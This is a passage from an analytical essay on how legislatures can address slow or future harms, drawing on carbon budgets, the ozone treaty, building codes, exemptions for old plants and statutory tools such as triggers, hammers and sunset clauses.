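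| Budget period | Limit, million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | Met, 1% below the limit |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | Met, 14% below |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | Met, 15% below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | In progress |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | |
| 2038–42 | 535 | |

Britain has met every completed carbon budget, but the recession after 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic made this easier. Much of the early reduction came from replacing coal in power stations, which most households hardly noticed. The later budgets are much tighter, and the last two also cover international flights and shipping. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports that the committee expects the newest budget to require heat pumps, electric cars and less meat and dairy.

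The legally binding duty to meet carbon budgets works mainly through the courts and Parliament, not through fines on ministers. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting future budgets were unlawful, partly because ministers had too little information about whether the policies would work. The government had to write new plans. A judge can therefore demand a credible plan years before anyone knows whether the country will miss its target.

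The agreement between the parties has since ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Ward (2025) disputes her claims about it in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Badenoch had supported the net-zero target when her party adopted it in government. By July 2026 she was refusing to let people who believed in such targets stand as Conservative candidates, according to Left Foot Forward's *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026).

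MPs still approved the budget for 2038–42 in June 2026. Holder, in *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*, reports a comfortable majority, with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives and Reform UK against. In September a Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, was due to ask the Commons to abolish the Act and the committee, but his party withdrew the motion the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who attacks the plan in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, concedes that the party may have withdrawn it for procedural reasons, since Bowie had just become its energy spokesman.

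The Act has so far survived several changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party. But Britain has few veto points, which made the Act easier to pass and would also make it easier to repeal. Its main protection is the political damage a government would risk by repealing it, and that deterrent has weakened now that a major party openly says it intends to do so.

### Which democracies make voters pay

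Britain and the United States are only two countries, and both are famous cases. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* (Finnegan, 2022) uses a broader comparison to test two of the conditions that Jacobs found in pension policy: electoral safety and the capacity to overcome organised opposition.

Finnegan's working paper of the same name (2019) covers 18 rich democracies from 1995 to 2009. Counting climate laws would treat a strict law and a symbolic one alike, so Finnegan used estimates of how far all of a country's policies together raised the cost of carbon-based energy. For an energy source *E*, the measure is

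λ*ᴱ* = *Zᴱ* − *pᴱ*,

where *pᴱ* is the world market price and *Zᴱ* is what the energy effectively costs the user once taxes, subsidies and regulations have had their effect. If oil sells for $400 a tonne and policy makes it cost a user the equivalent of $600, the gap is $200. A negative figure means that policy subsidises the fuel.

The average gap was $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and $13 in France. It was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States. All these countries had known about climate change since at least the mid-1980s and had accepted the same goal in 1992, so differences in knowledge cannot easily explain the results.

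Costs were higher in countries with proportional representation, where a party's share of seats closely follows its share of votes. Finnegan argues that a governing party in these countries loses fewer seats when its vote falls slightly, and that voters find it harder to blame one party in a coalition. Costs were also higher where governments routinely negotiated policy with employers' associations and unions. Industry in those countries can bargain privately for exemptions, so it has less need to campaign against the whole policy.

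Consumers paid for most of the difference. In the comparison between countries, such negotiation was linked about ten times as strongly to costs for consumers as to costs for producers, and the link with producers' costs was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Danish consumers paid about $1,000 more per tonne than Danish producers. This evidence suggests that strict climate policy has often charged households while sparing factories.

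Surprisingly, veto points had no clear effect on overall costs once Finnegan took the other factors into account. This is weak evidence that veto points do not matter, because the sample was only 18 countries, and Campos and colleagues cite another cross-national study in which veto points did reduce the adoption of climate policies. Still, Canada's record suggests that a parliamentary system does not guarantee early action.

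Electoral systems hardly changed during the period, so Finnegan could compare them only across a small sample of countries, which differ in many other ways. The evidence on employers and unions is better, because their role changed over time in nine of the countries and costs tended to rise when it grew. The measure also counts any tax on fuel as climate policy, whatever its purpose. *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels*, by Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross, concludes that fuel taxes worldwide depend on a country's income and need for revenue rather than on its environmental commitments, so Denmark may have taxed fuel partly to raise money.

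Later work by Finnegan and others avoids some of these difficulties by studying the oil shocks of the 1970s, which hit every importing country at once. Campos and colleagues report that countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high afterwards, while countries with winner-takes-all elections let them fall by 20% to 40% in real terms over the next decade. The difference appeared only where unions supported the taxes or stayed neutral.

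The same review describes a comparison of renewable energy subsidies in Germany and Britain. Germany has only about a quarter more people than Britain, but its consumers bore costs of €7 billion a year without the policy being reversed. The British government retreated when costs reached about £1 billion, under pressure from newspapers and its own MPs. When the German government tried to cut solar subsidies in 2012, the upper house blocked the cut.

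Britain appears to lead more in setting climate targets than in raising prices that voters can see. Its governments did not raise the main tax on petrol and diesel between 2011 and 2025, although the law required them to cut emissions throughout that period. Even countries that do impose such costs may not keep them in a crisis. *We'll Miss Gasoline Taxes When They're Gone* (Fox, 2026) reports that when the Iran war pushed up petrol prices in 2026, several European countries reduced fuel taxes and at least three American states suspended theirs.

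### Damage without a deadline

Support for binding climate rules has not grown with the damage, even though gradual harm might be expected to be easier for legislatures than sudden harm, because each year brings more evidence and they can tighten a rule as the damage grows. In 1989 the US Senate passed its modest climate bill without a dissenting vote, but by 2022 no Republican senator would vote for tax credits. Britain's two main parties agreed on climate policy in 2008 but were opposed by 2026, when the country had its hottest summer on record. Carbon Brief found that heatwaves had led hospitals to cancel more than 1,000 operations that year (Carbon Brief's *UK policy*).

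These are the positions of parties, which can change while voters' opinions stay much the same. Visible damage may still have an effect, since support might have fallen further without it. But these positions count against the idea that legislators will act once the harm is plain enough.

Climate damage builds slowly, so a legislature has no particular reason to act in one year rather than another. A hot summer may be followed by a cooler one. Climate policy can affect people much sooner, through higher energy bills or, as Stokes found in Ontario, a wind turbine nearby. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* reports a parliamentary committee's warning that public consent "cannot be assumed" when costs come early and unevenly and benefits come later or are harder to see. Heatwaves also increase demand for protection from heat, such as cooler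 hospitals, which competes with emissions cuts for money.

The delay matters more for climate change than for many other slow harms. A river can recover within years after a city stops discharging sewage into it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if a legislature waits until the damage is intolerable, most of that damage will remain after it acts.

The record is less bleak outside the two countries. Campos and colleagues cite a finding that 81% of the climate measures the European Union has adopted since 1992 remain in force. Through several recessions and many changes of government, the EU kept its long-term targets while replacing individual policies that failed.

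## How early rules change the size of later harm

A climate law can survive for decades without reducing emissions much. To judge how much delay matters, one has to estimate how much a legislature reduces later harm by acting sooner.

An early rule can reduce the hazard itself, as when a ban keeps a dangerous chemical out of the air. It can reduce exposure, by keeping people off a flood plain or requiring stronger houses. It can improve the response, by giving officials the plans, supplies and legal powers they need. It can also steer investment before a technology becomes entrenched. A power station may run for forty years or more, so a rule that applies when a company chooses what to build can prevent decades of pollution that would be expensive to stop later.

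Some of these effects multiply. Roughly,

expected harm = chance of the event × number of people exposed × share of them harmed.

Three rules that each cut one factor by 20% would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the original harm. This assumes that the rules do not interfere with one another, but sometimes they do. For example, a levee makes floods rarer, and people may then build more houses behind it.

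### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. They expected the chlorine to destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, but nobody had yet measured any such loss.

In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate substances it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere, without waiting for proof. The next year, federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to cheap propellants such as butane. But other uses kept growing, and by 1987 world output of the two main CFCs was back near its 1974 level.

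In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring, a loss now called the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which richer countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0.

*Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* attributes the treaty's rapid adoption to the ozone hole, which is probably only part of the explanation. Countries had agreed on a framework for cooperation two months before the British paper reporting the hole appeared, and scientists did not establish that chlorine was causing the hole until just after the treaty was signed.

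The industry's interests had also changed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. American producers feared that their own government would restrict them alone, so they had reason to prefer a treaty that also bound their European rivals, and they could hope to sell the more expensive substitutes. The threat of regulation was one reason companies developed these substitutes, whose existence is often given as the reason ozone was an easy problem. Some of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down.

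The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after scientists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, and after the ozone hole had formed, but before most of the skin cancer and crop damage that further ozone loss would have caused. Its 1987 limits were too weak because CFCs stay in the air for decades, so halving their use would still have let chlorine build up. In 1990 governments agreed to a full phase-out, and in 1992 they brought it forward. They could do this quickly because the treaty already provided for regular reviews.

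### The world avoided

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. The model linked atmospheric chemistry to temperature and winds, so ozone loss could alter the circulation and cause further loss. In the simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

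Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also accounted for the damage that extra ultraviolet radiation would have done to plants without the treaty. Damaged plants absorb less carbon dioxide, so the air would have held an extra 115 to 235 parts per million by the end of the century, enough to cause 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C.

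Scientists have been able to check the models' predictions for a world with the treaty. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* describes measurements of ultraviolet radiation at 17 sites between 1996 and 2018. The trends were small or undetectable, as the models predicted. This is good evidence that the models' chemistry is right, but it cannot show what people would have done without the treaty.

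The simulated damage depends heavily on the assumption that CFC production would grow 3% a year, which would have multiplied it about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. That rate was plausible in the 1980s, when production was growing even faster. But governments and companies would surely have reacted before two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. Paul Young, whose team ran the simulation, is quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* as hoping that the world would never have reached that state.

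Estimates of the lives saved have a similar weakness. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation* cites an EPA model in which the treaty prevents 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out that the model assumes people would not have changed how much time they spent in the sun.

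The simulations also compare the treaty with no treaty, whereas a legislature usually chooses between acting now and acting later. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) quotes Young and colleagues' suggestion that ozone could be used to study the effects of delay.

If production had started at 1 unit a year in 1987 and grown by 3% annually, ten more years without limits would have added about 11.5 units, while the 78 years from the treaty to 2065 would have added about 300. A ten-year delay therefore accounts for less than 4% of the production in the unregulated case. The delay would still have been a serious mistake, since about 60% of the most common CFC remains in the air after fifty years. But the famous figures compare the treaty with never acting, so they greatly overstate the value of having acted ten years sooner.

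### Houses that survive storms and fires

Building codes allow a more direct comparison, because the same storm or fire hits houses built under different rules. Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992, and ten years later a strict statewide code for new houses took effect. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of insurance payments to study the code in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*. They estimated that it reduced wind damage by up to 72%, saved $6 for every extra dollar of building cost, and paid for itself in about eight years.

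*Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 593,663 claims and 18 storms. The code added about $3,254 to the cost of an average new house and avoided $10,093 of damage within ten years. Over fifty years, the estimated saving was only $2.37 per dollar spent. *Characteristics of Resilient Cities and the Positive Impacts of Building Codes* (Simmons and Czajkowski, 2019) later gave a range of $2 to $8. These estimates all favour the code but are below the $15 per dollar that Healy and Malhotra estimated for federal prevention spending.

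The decade studied included 2004 and 2005, when seven major hurricanes struck Florida, so the savings would have been smaller in a calmer decade. The effect of the code is also hard to separate from the effect of age, because a house built after 2002 has a newer roof as well as a stronger one.

A study of California deals with the problem of age better. After a fire in Oakland killed 25 people in 1991, the state began requiring fire-resistant roofs on new houses in many high-risk areas. In 2008 it added rules for walls, windows and vents. Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records of 55,408 houses in the path of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states. They compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire.

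A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40%. Among houses built before the rules changed, newer ones did no better than older ones, and in places without the rules the newest houses did only slightly better than old ones, so age alone cannot explain the result. Having a house within ten metres that met the code, rather than an older one, also lowered a home's risk by about 2.5 percentage points. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2026), also finds that the codes protected both the houses built under them and their neighbours.

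Whether the code is worth its cost depends on how often fires come. Baylis and Boomhower estimated that about a third of owners would have taken the precautions anyway, so the precautions themselves reduce the chance of losing a house in a fire by 19.5 points. Losing a house costs about $978,000 in all, which makes the expected saving about $191,000 per fire. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar saved every year for forty years is worth about $18 today. Meeting the code adds $15,660 to the cost of a new house, so it breaks even when the yearly chance of a fire is

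$15,660 / ($191,000 × 18) ≈ 0.46%,

close to the 0.45% that they report for a house with no near neighbours. With four near neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.27%. Many places in California have a lower risk than that, and there the case for the code depends on other benefits, such as cheaper firefighting.

Bringing an existing house up to the same standard costs about $62,760, four times as much. By the same arithmetic, this is worthwhile only where the chance of a fire is above about 1.8% a year, which is true of very few places. The difference is an example, in dollars, of the extra cost of late control that Collingridge described. The ratio would be lower for a partial retrofit, since this estimate includes replacing the whole roof and all the exterior walls.

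Both states adopted their codes only after the disasters of 1991 and 1992, but the codes were in place for later storms and fires. Researchers can measure the benefit because such disasters recur.

### Counting what climate laws achieve

Climate laws far outnumber building codes, but a fair comparison is harder to find. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 1,092 climate laws, including executive orders, in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They tested whether a country's carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output fell after it adopted another law. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, trends that all countries shared, income, the business cycle, the weather and the rule of law.

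Each law was associated with a 0.78% reduction in its first three years and 1.79% after that. To estimate what a country would have emitted with no climate laws, they used the formula

emissions without laws = actual emissions × exp(0.0078 × recent laws + 0.0179 × older laws).

A country with three recent climate laws and six older ones would have emitted about 14% more without them. Across all the countries studied, climate laws cut emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016 and by 38 billion tonnes over the whole period, which is about one year of global emissions.

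When Eskander and Fankhauser counted acts of parliament and executive orders separately, they found that nearly all the emissions reductions came from the acts, while the orders had no significant effect. Enforcement also seemed to matter, since the estimated long-term reduction from a law ranged from 0.27% where the rule of law was weakest to 2.43% where it was strongest.

These are correlations, and countries do not pass climate laws at random. A government may pass one because its coal industry is already shrinking, or because voters who want the law are also buying efficient cars. The method counts symbolic and strict laws equally, a problem that Finnegan's measure of energy costs avoids. The database also leaves out laws that were later repealed, such as Australia's 2011 law, so some failures are missing. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal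 Evaluations* (2026) lists other problems, including companies that change their behaviour before a law takes effect and factories that move their emissions across a border.

Later estimates are lower, although they cover fewer countries. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, applied the same model to 3,917 policies in 43 countries and found a saving of 3.1 billion tonnes in 2022. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, searched first for sudden falls in emissions and then for policies that might explain them. They considered about 1,500 policies in 41 countries but found only 69 large falls. They matched 63 of these to policies, with total savings between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes.

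Arvanitopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the search for sudden falls, which misses policies that work gradually. That seems right, but even the matches are less certain than they look. The 1,500 policies amount to about nine for each sector in each country, so a window of two years around any date would often contain one by chance. Britain's power stations, for example, cut emissions sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013, but the government was also subsidising renewable energy, tightening pollution standards and planning to close coal plants.

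OECD's *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a review of 187 studies, reports that policies typically reduce emissions by about 5% a year compared with no policy, with wide variation. Climate laws therefore probably reduce emissions, but estimates of the total reduction differ severalfold. The estimates also provide little evidence about the effect of timing. Older laws have a larger effect, as one would expect if laws change what people build, but this does not show that a law passed in 1990 would have achieved more than the same law passed in 2000.

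### Exemptions that stored up harm

An early rule can also preserve a hazard if it exempts whatever already exists. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict national standards for new power plants but left existing ones largely to the states, which were often lenient. Many people expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but the rule made replacing them more expensive, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running.

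Suppose an old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, a modern plant 6, and a modern plant with full pollution controls 2. With no rule, the owner replaces the old plant after 10 years, and emissions over 30 years total 100 + 120 = 220. Now suppose a rule requires full controls on new plants but exempts old ones. If this makes a new plant so expensive that the owner keeps the old one for all 30 years, the rule increases total emissions to 300. If the exemption instead expired after 10 years and the owner then switched to a plant with full controls, the total would be 100 + 40 = 140.

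The figures are invented, but old plants did keep running for decades. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 and 75% of the sulphur dioxide from generating it. Some would have stayed open even without the exemption because coal was cheap. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption the Act's tragic flaw in *Struggling for Air* (2016). The Act still reduced pollution greatly, and might not have passed if it had threatened every existing plant.

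The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but it let about 62,000 existing ones stay on the market without new testing. To restrict one of these, the agency had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency did so for only a handful of substances in forty years. In 1991 a court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, which had taken ten years to prepare. Congress did not require a systematic review of existing chemicals until 2016.

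The EPA had relied on the same Act for its part in the 1978 ban on CFCs in spray cans. So the agency could act when substitutes were cheap, but it could not meet the burden of proof when an industry resisted.

According to Simmons and Czajkowski, Florida's building code exempted towns in the Panhandle, in the north-west of the state, from some of the costlier requirements, partly because people thought violent hurricanes were less likely there. The storms of 2004 and 2005 showed that this was wrong. The state ended the exemption in 2007, but houses built under it may stand for decades.

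Exemptions for existing buildings and equipment are popular because current owners know what a rule would cost them, while those who would build replacements may not yet be in business. Exemptions can also be sensible when retrofitting is expensive, as it is for houses in California. An exemption does the most damage when it never expires and makes the old equipment more valuable. California limited this problem by requiring owners to use fire-resistant materials when they replaced most of a roof. Some of its oldest houses survived fires better than slightly newer ones, possibly because their owners had already replaced the roofs.

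### When the disaster has never happened

None of these methods works directly for an engineered pandemic. Chemists could model the ozone layer because chlorine reacts with ozone the same way whatever the law says, but an attacker can look for a way round a new rule. Researchers also cannot compare laboratories that followed the rules with those that did not across a hundred such pandemics.

One option is to study smaller, more frequent events. Suppose laboratories have 200 accidental infections a year and one in 10,000 would start a pandemic, so the yearly chance of a pandemic is about 2%. If a rule halves the number of infections, officials will see the change within a year or two and might conclude that the chance of a pandemic has fallen to 1%. That conclusion is correct only if the rule prevents the most dangerous accidents as well as the minor ones. Better gloves, for example, might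 prevent most needle injuries but not infections caused by a faulty air filter.

Governments can also test a safeguard, for example by placing fake orders for dangerous DNA and counting how many suppliers refuse. Even if each supplier independently catches 90% of such orders, an attacker who tries five suppliers has a 41% chance of getting at least one order filled (1 − 0.9⁵). If one supplier does not screen at all, an attacker who finds it will always succeed. A test can also cover the wrong danger, as the Federal Reserve's stress scenario did in the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

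The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Protecting a finished house from fire costs four times as much as protecting a new one, and this can be known before any fire happens. Engineers could similarly compare the cost of building screening into benchtop DNA machines now with the cost of recalling thousands of them later. A legislature could then see how much more expensive the same protection becomes with each year of waiting, though it still would not know how likely an attack is.

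## Ways to write a statute that lasts

If the same protection costs more with each year of delay, a legislature that acts only occasionally needs statutes that keep working without further legislation. Gould and Van Loo advise Congress, when it does pass a law on a future risk, to assume that later Congresses and agencies will do too little, and so to go further than it would if it could rely on them. Gould and Van Loo think industry can get a strict rule weakened more easily than the public can get a weak one strengthened. Romano expects laws passed after a crisis to contain serious mistakes and would rather have those laws expire.

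### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger is a clause that takes effect by itself once a stated condition is met. It can make agreement easier, because two senators who disagree about whether AI will cause mass unemployment might still agree on what the government should do if unemployment passes a certain level.

Banks tend to lend too freely in a boom and too little in a slump, and regulators have often made both worse. Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to try to make banks hold more capital in good times, but the wording is weak. It says only that regulators "shall seek to make" the requirements work this way. The regulators created an extra buffer of up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and left its level to their judgement. The Federal Reserve kept it at zero throughout the long expansion before the pandemic.

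Gould and Van Loo would have preferred a formula. Bank supervisors from the main economies had published one in 2010, as a guide. Let *g* be the gap, in percentage points, between a country's ratio of private credit to national output and the long-run trend of that ratio. The buffer is zero if *g* is below 2 and 2.5% if it is above 10. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (*g* − 2) / 8,

so a gap of 6 points requires a buffer of 1.25%. This would have required American banks to hold more capital before the crisis of 2007–10. But the boom had also pushed up the trend, and credit then stayed below it for most of the 2010s. In those years the formula would have set the buffer at zero too, so the Act's weak wording probably made little difference.

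A trigger can also respond too late. In 1991 Congress required regulators to restrict a bank automatically, for example by limiting its growth, when its capital fell below set levels. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Capital often falls only after a bank's other problems are well advanced. Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was 12.1% a few months before it failed, far too high to set off the restrictions.

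Gould and Van Loo think the risk of choosing a bad trigger is a weak objection to using one. They argue that a trigger that is too weak leaves the public no worse off than having none, and that Congress can easily loosen one that is too strict. However, a weak trigger may persuade legislators that they have already dealt with the problem. And while large banks can get a strict rule loosened, a small laboratory or the patients waiting for its drug may not be able to.

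New technologies make it harder to choose what to measure. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass rules now that would tighten on a sliding scale as AI models become more powerful. Companies would know in advance which rules would apply at each level of capability. But they would also have a reason to keep their models just below each step, a common complaint about the thresholds in AI bills.

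A legislature can separate a rule from the finding that triggers it. Lazarus (2010), in *Super Wicked Problems and Climate Change*, suggests that Congress decide in advance what should happen at each level of danger, and let a more politically independent body decide which level applies. Congress did something similar in 1990, when it set progressively stricter duties for five classes of smog, from "marginal" to "extreme", and left the EPA to classify each area. Members could vote for the strictest duties without naming the cities that would face them, so it was harder for voters to trace the decision to them.

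### Deadlines with a hammer

Agencies often miss the deadlines that legislatures set. In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write its main regulations on hazardous waste. The agency missed the deadline, and opponents of the delay sued. A federal court in Washington ordered the EPA to issue the rules by December 1979, then by autumn 1980, and then had to set another date (*State of Ill. v. Gorsuch*, 1981). *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991) reports that the EPA issued the last of them in July 1982, more than four years late.

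Congress responded in 1984 with a law so detailed that, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, much of it reads like a set of agency regulations. The law divided hazardous wastes into groups and gave the EPA deadlines between November 1986 and May 1990 to decide how companies must treat each group before putting it in or on the ground. If the agency missed the final deadline for a waste, a default rule of the kind lawyers call a hammer barred anyone from disposing of that waste on land, even after treating it.

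Hill, a lawyer at the EPA, says the agency issued all these standards on time. The list of releases in EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* shows that the agency completed the last set on the final day allowed, 8 May 1990, exactly five and a half years after the president signed the law.

The hammer worked partly by changing what industry wanted. A company could previously save money by suing to delay a rule, but under the 1984 law the same delay might leave it with waste it could not legally dispose of.

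Other parts of the law allow a rough comparison. Congress also told the EPA to issue standards for certain underground tanks by 1 March 1985, without a comparable penalty, and Environmental Law Reporter (1986) records that the agency missed the date. The EPA issued rules on burning hazardous waste as fuel only under a court order. Because the agency and the statute were the same, this is better evidence than most on how to design a law. But the comparison covers only a few deadlines, and Congress may have attached penalties to the rules it cared about most, which the EPA might have put first anyway.

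A hammer has to be harsh enough to make delay unattractive, but not so harsh that nobody believes the government would let it take effect. The 1984 law let the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if treatment capacity was too low. Its rule for existing waste ponds was harsher. Most had to install double liners within four years, and Hill reports that this forced more than 90% of them to close. A default that halted all vaccine research because an agency was late with a biosecurity rule would probably not be credible.

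The Dodd-Frank Act set mortgage requirements that would bind lenders if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau missed its deadline for issuing rules, a device known as a hammer. The bureau issued the main mortgage rules on time, in January 2013. Its rule on arbitration clauses, which had no such deadline, took seven years, and Congress cancelled it a few months later.

### Inspectors, money and more than one enforcer

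A legislature can also require a minimum number of inspections. Congress authorised examinations of national banks in 1863 and within about a year required two annually. It later set minimums for underground mines, offshore oil platforms and risky food factories, after disasters in each industry. It is easy to check whether an agency has met a minimum, but setting one does not give the agency the staff to meet it. The Labor Department's inspector general found that in the 2006 fiscal year the mine-safety agency failed to complete the required inspections at 107 of 731 underground coal mines, partly for lack of staff. The number of inspections is also a poor measure of how thorough they were.

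Agencies therefore need reliable funding. Most depend on Congress for money every year, which gives a regulated industry repeated chances to weaken them quietly. The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. Lazarus suggested funding climate regulation similarly, from the sale of emissions permits.

The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding arrangement in 2024, but in February 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to take the next instalment. In July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a fixed measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. Independent funding protects an agency from neglect by Congress better than from a hostile majority or a director who declines the money.

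A statute is less vulnerable to one agency's retreat when others can also enforce it. The Dodd-Frank Act lets states set stricter consumer protections than the federal minimum, and lets state officials enforce some of the federal rules. In March 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped a fraud-related lawsuit against the operator of Zelle, a payment network. New York's attorney general brought a similar case under state law that August. Overlapping authority should work this way, although one state's lawsuit is a limited substitute for national enforcement.

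The hazardous-waste law also set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Hill notes that by December 1990 the EPA had authorised 46 states to run the basic programme. In bills on AI, Congress is weighing this approach against a single national standard. Gould and Van Loo suggest compromises, such as exempting small firms from state rules or turning a requirement into federal law once enough states have adopted it.

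Rewards can also encourage private individuals to report dangers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and Gould and Van Loo put the average award at $6.2 million. Rewards are smaller for people who report dangers to the financial system, possibly because publicity could start a bank run. Publicity about a dangerous pathogen could also do harm. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that problem. But rewards paid out of fines require someone to have broken a rule, so they do little to expose dangerous conduct that is still legal.

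### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. As Gersen points out in a study of temporary legislation, renewal means passing a new law through both chambers and getting it signed. Veto points, which normally protect an existing law, therefore help its opponents when it is about to expire.

Romano favours sunset clauses for financial laws passed after a crisis, because mistakes in these laws otherwise tend to persist. An expiry date forces the legislature to review the law when it knows more. It may also make the law easier to pass, since doubtful members are agreeing only to a trial.

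Her disagreement with Gould and Van Loo can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a rule is a mistake, *a* the chance that the legislature would repeal a mistaken rule if it were permanent, and *b* the chance that it would renew a useful rule about to expire. Let *K* be the loss from keeping a mistaken rule and *H* the loss from losing a useful one. Then

expected loss from a permanent rule = *q*(1 − *a*)*K*,

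expected loss from a sunset clause = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)*H*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.4, *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.7, and either error would cost $10 billion. The permanent rule has an expected loss of $3.2 billion and Romano's sunset clause $1.8 billion, so the sunset clause is better. If losing a useful rule would instead cost $50 billion, the sunset clause's expected loss rises to $9 billion. The permanent rule is better once this cost, *H*, passes about $18 billion.

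Gould and Van Loo think *a* is high, because industry will campaign against a bad rule, and *b* is low, because few people will campaign for a good one. Romano would put *a* much lower. Each could be right about different laws. For catastrophic risks, the size of *H* often matters more than either probability, which favours permanent statutes.

An American law shows how much renewal depends on who wants it. After the attacks of 2001, Congress created a temporary programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers and property developers had a lot to lose if it ended, and Congress has renewed it several times. Some of the renewals made insurers bear more of the losses, which is the kind of correction Romano wants.

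The other law required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, and the industry's main trade group supported renewal. One senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme expired automatically, although hardly anyone had decided that the rules were a mistake. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

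The evidence that sunset clauses bring benefits is weaker than the argument for them. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of American states by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, found meaningful gains only where the threat of expiry was credible and the clause was well designed. It estimates a gain of roughly $3,000 per person in Tennessee, which seems too large for sunset laws alone to explain.

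One milder design is the experimental rule, which *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends when regulators do not know what works. It lets them try a rule without applying it to the whole country. This suits frequent harms better than an engineered pandemic, which would probably not occur during the trial. Lazarus would apply expiry dates selectively, by having courts presume that a later amendment relaxing a climate law lasts only a set number of years unless Congress said otherwise. This might have limited the damage from exemptions like the one for old power plants.

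### Sunrise clauses

A sunrise clause delays a rule's effect until a fixed date or until a condition is met. The British carbon budgets, set about twelve years ahead, work partly this way. *Tomorrow's Climate Law, Today* argues that the delay makes it politically easier for legislators to act because it postpones the costs of climate policy. Companies also have time to adapt and less reason to fight the law, since at a discount rate of 7%, a cost of $1 billion ten years from now is equivalent to about $508 million today.

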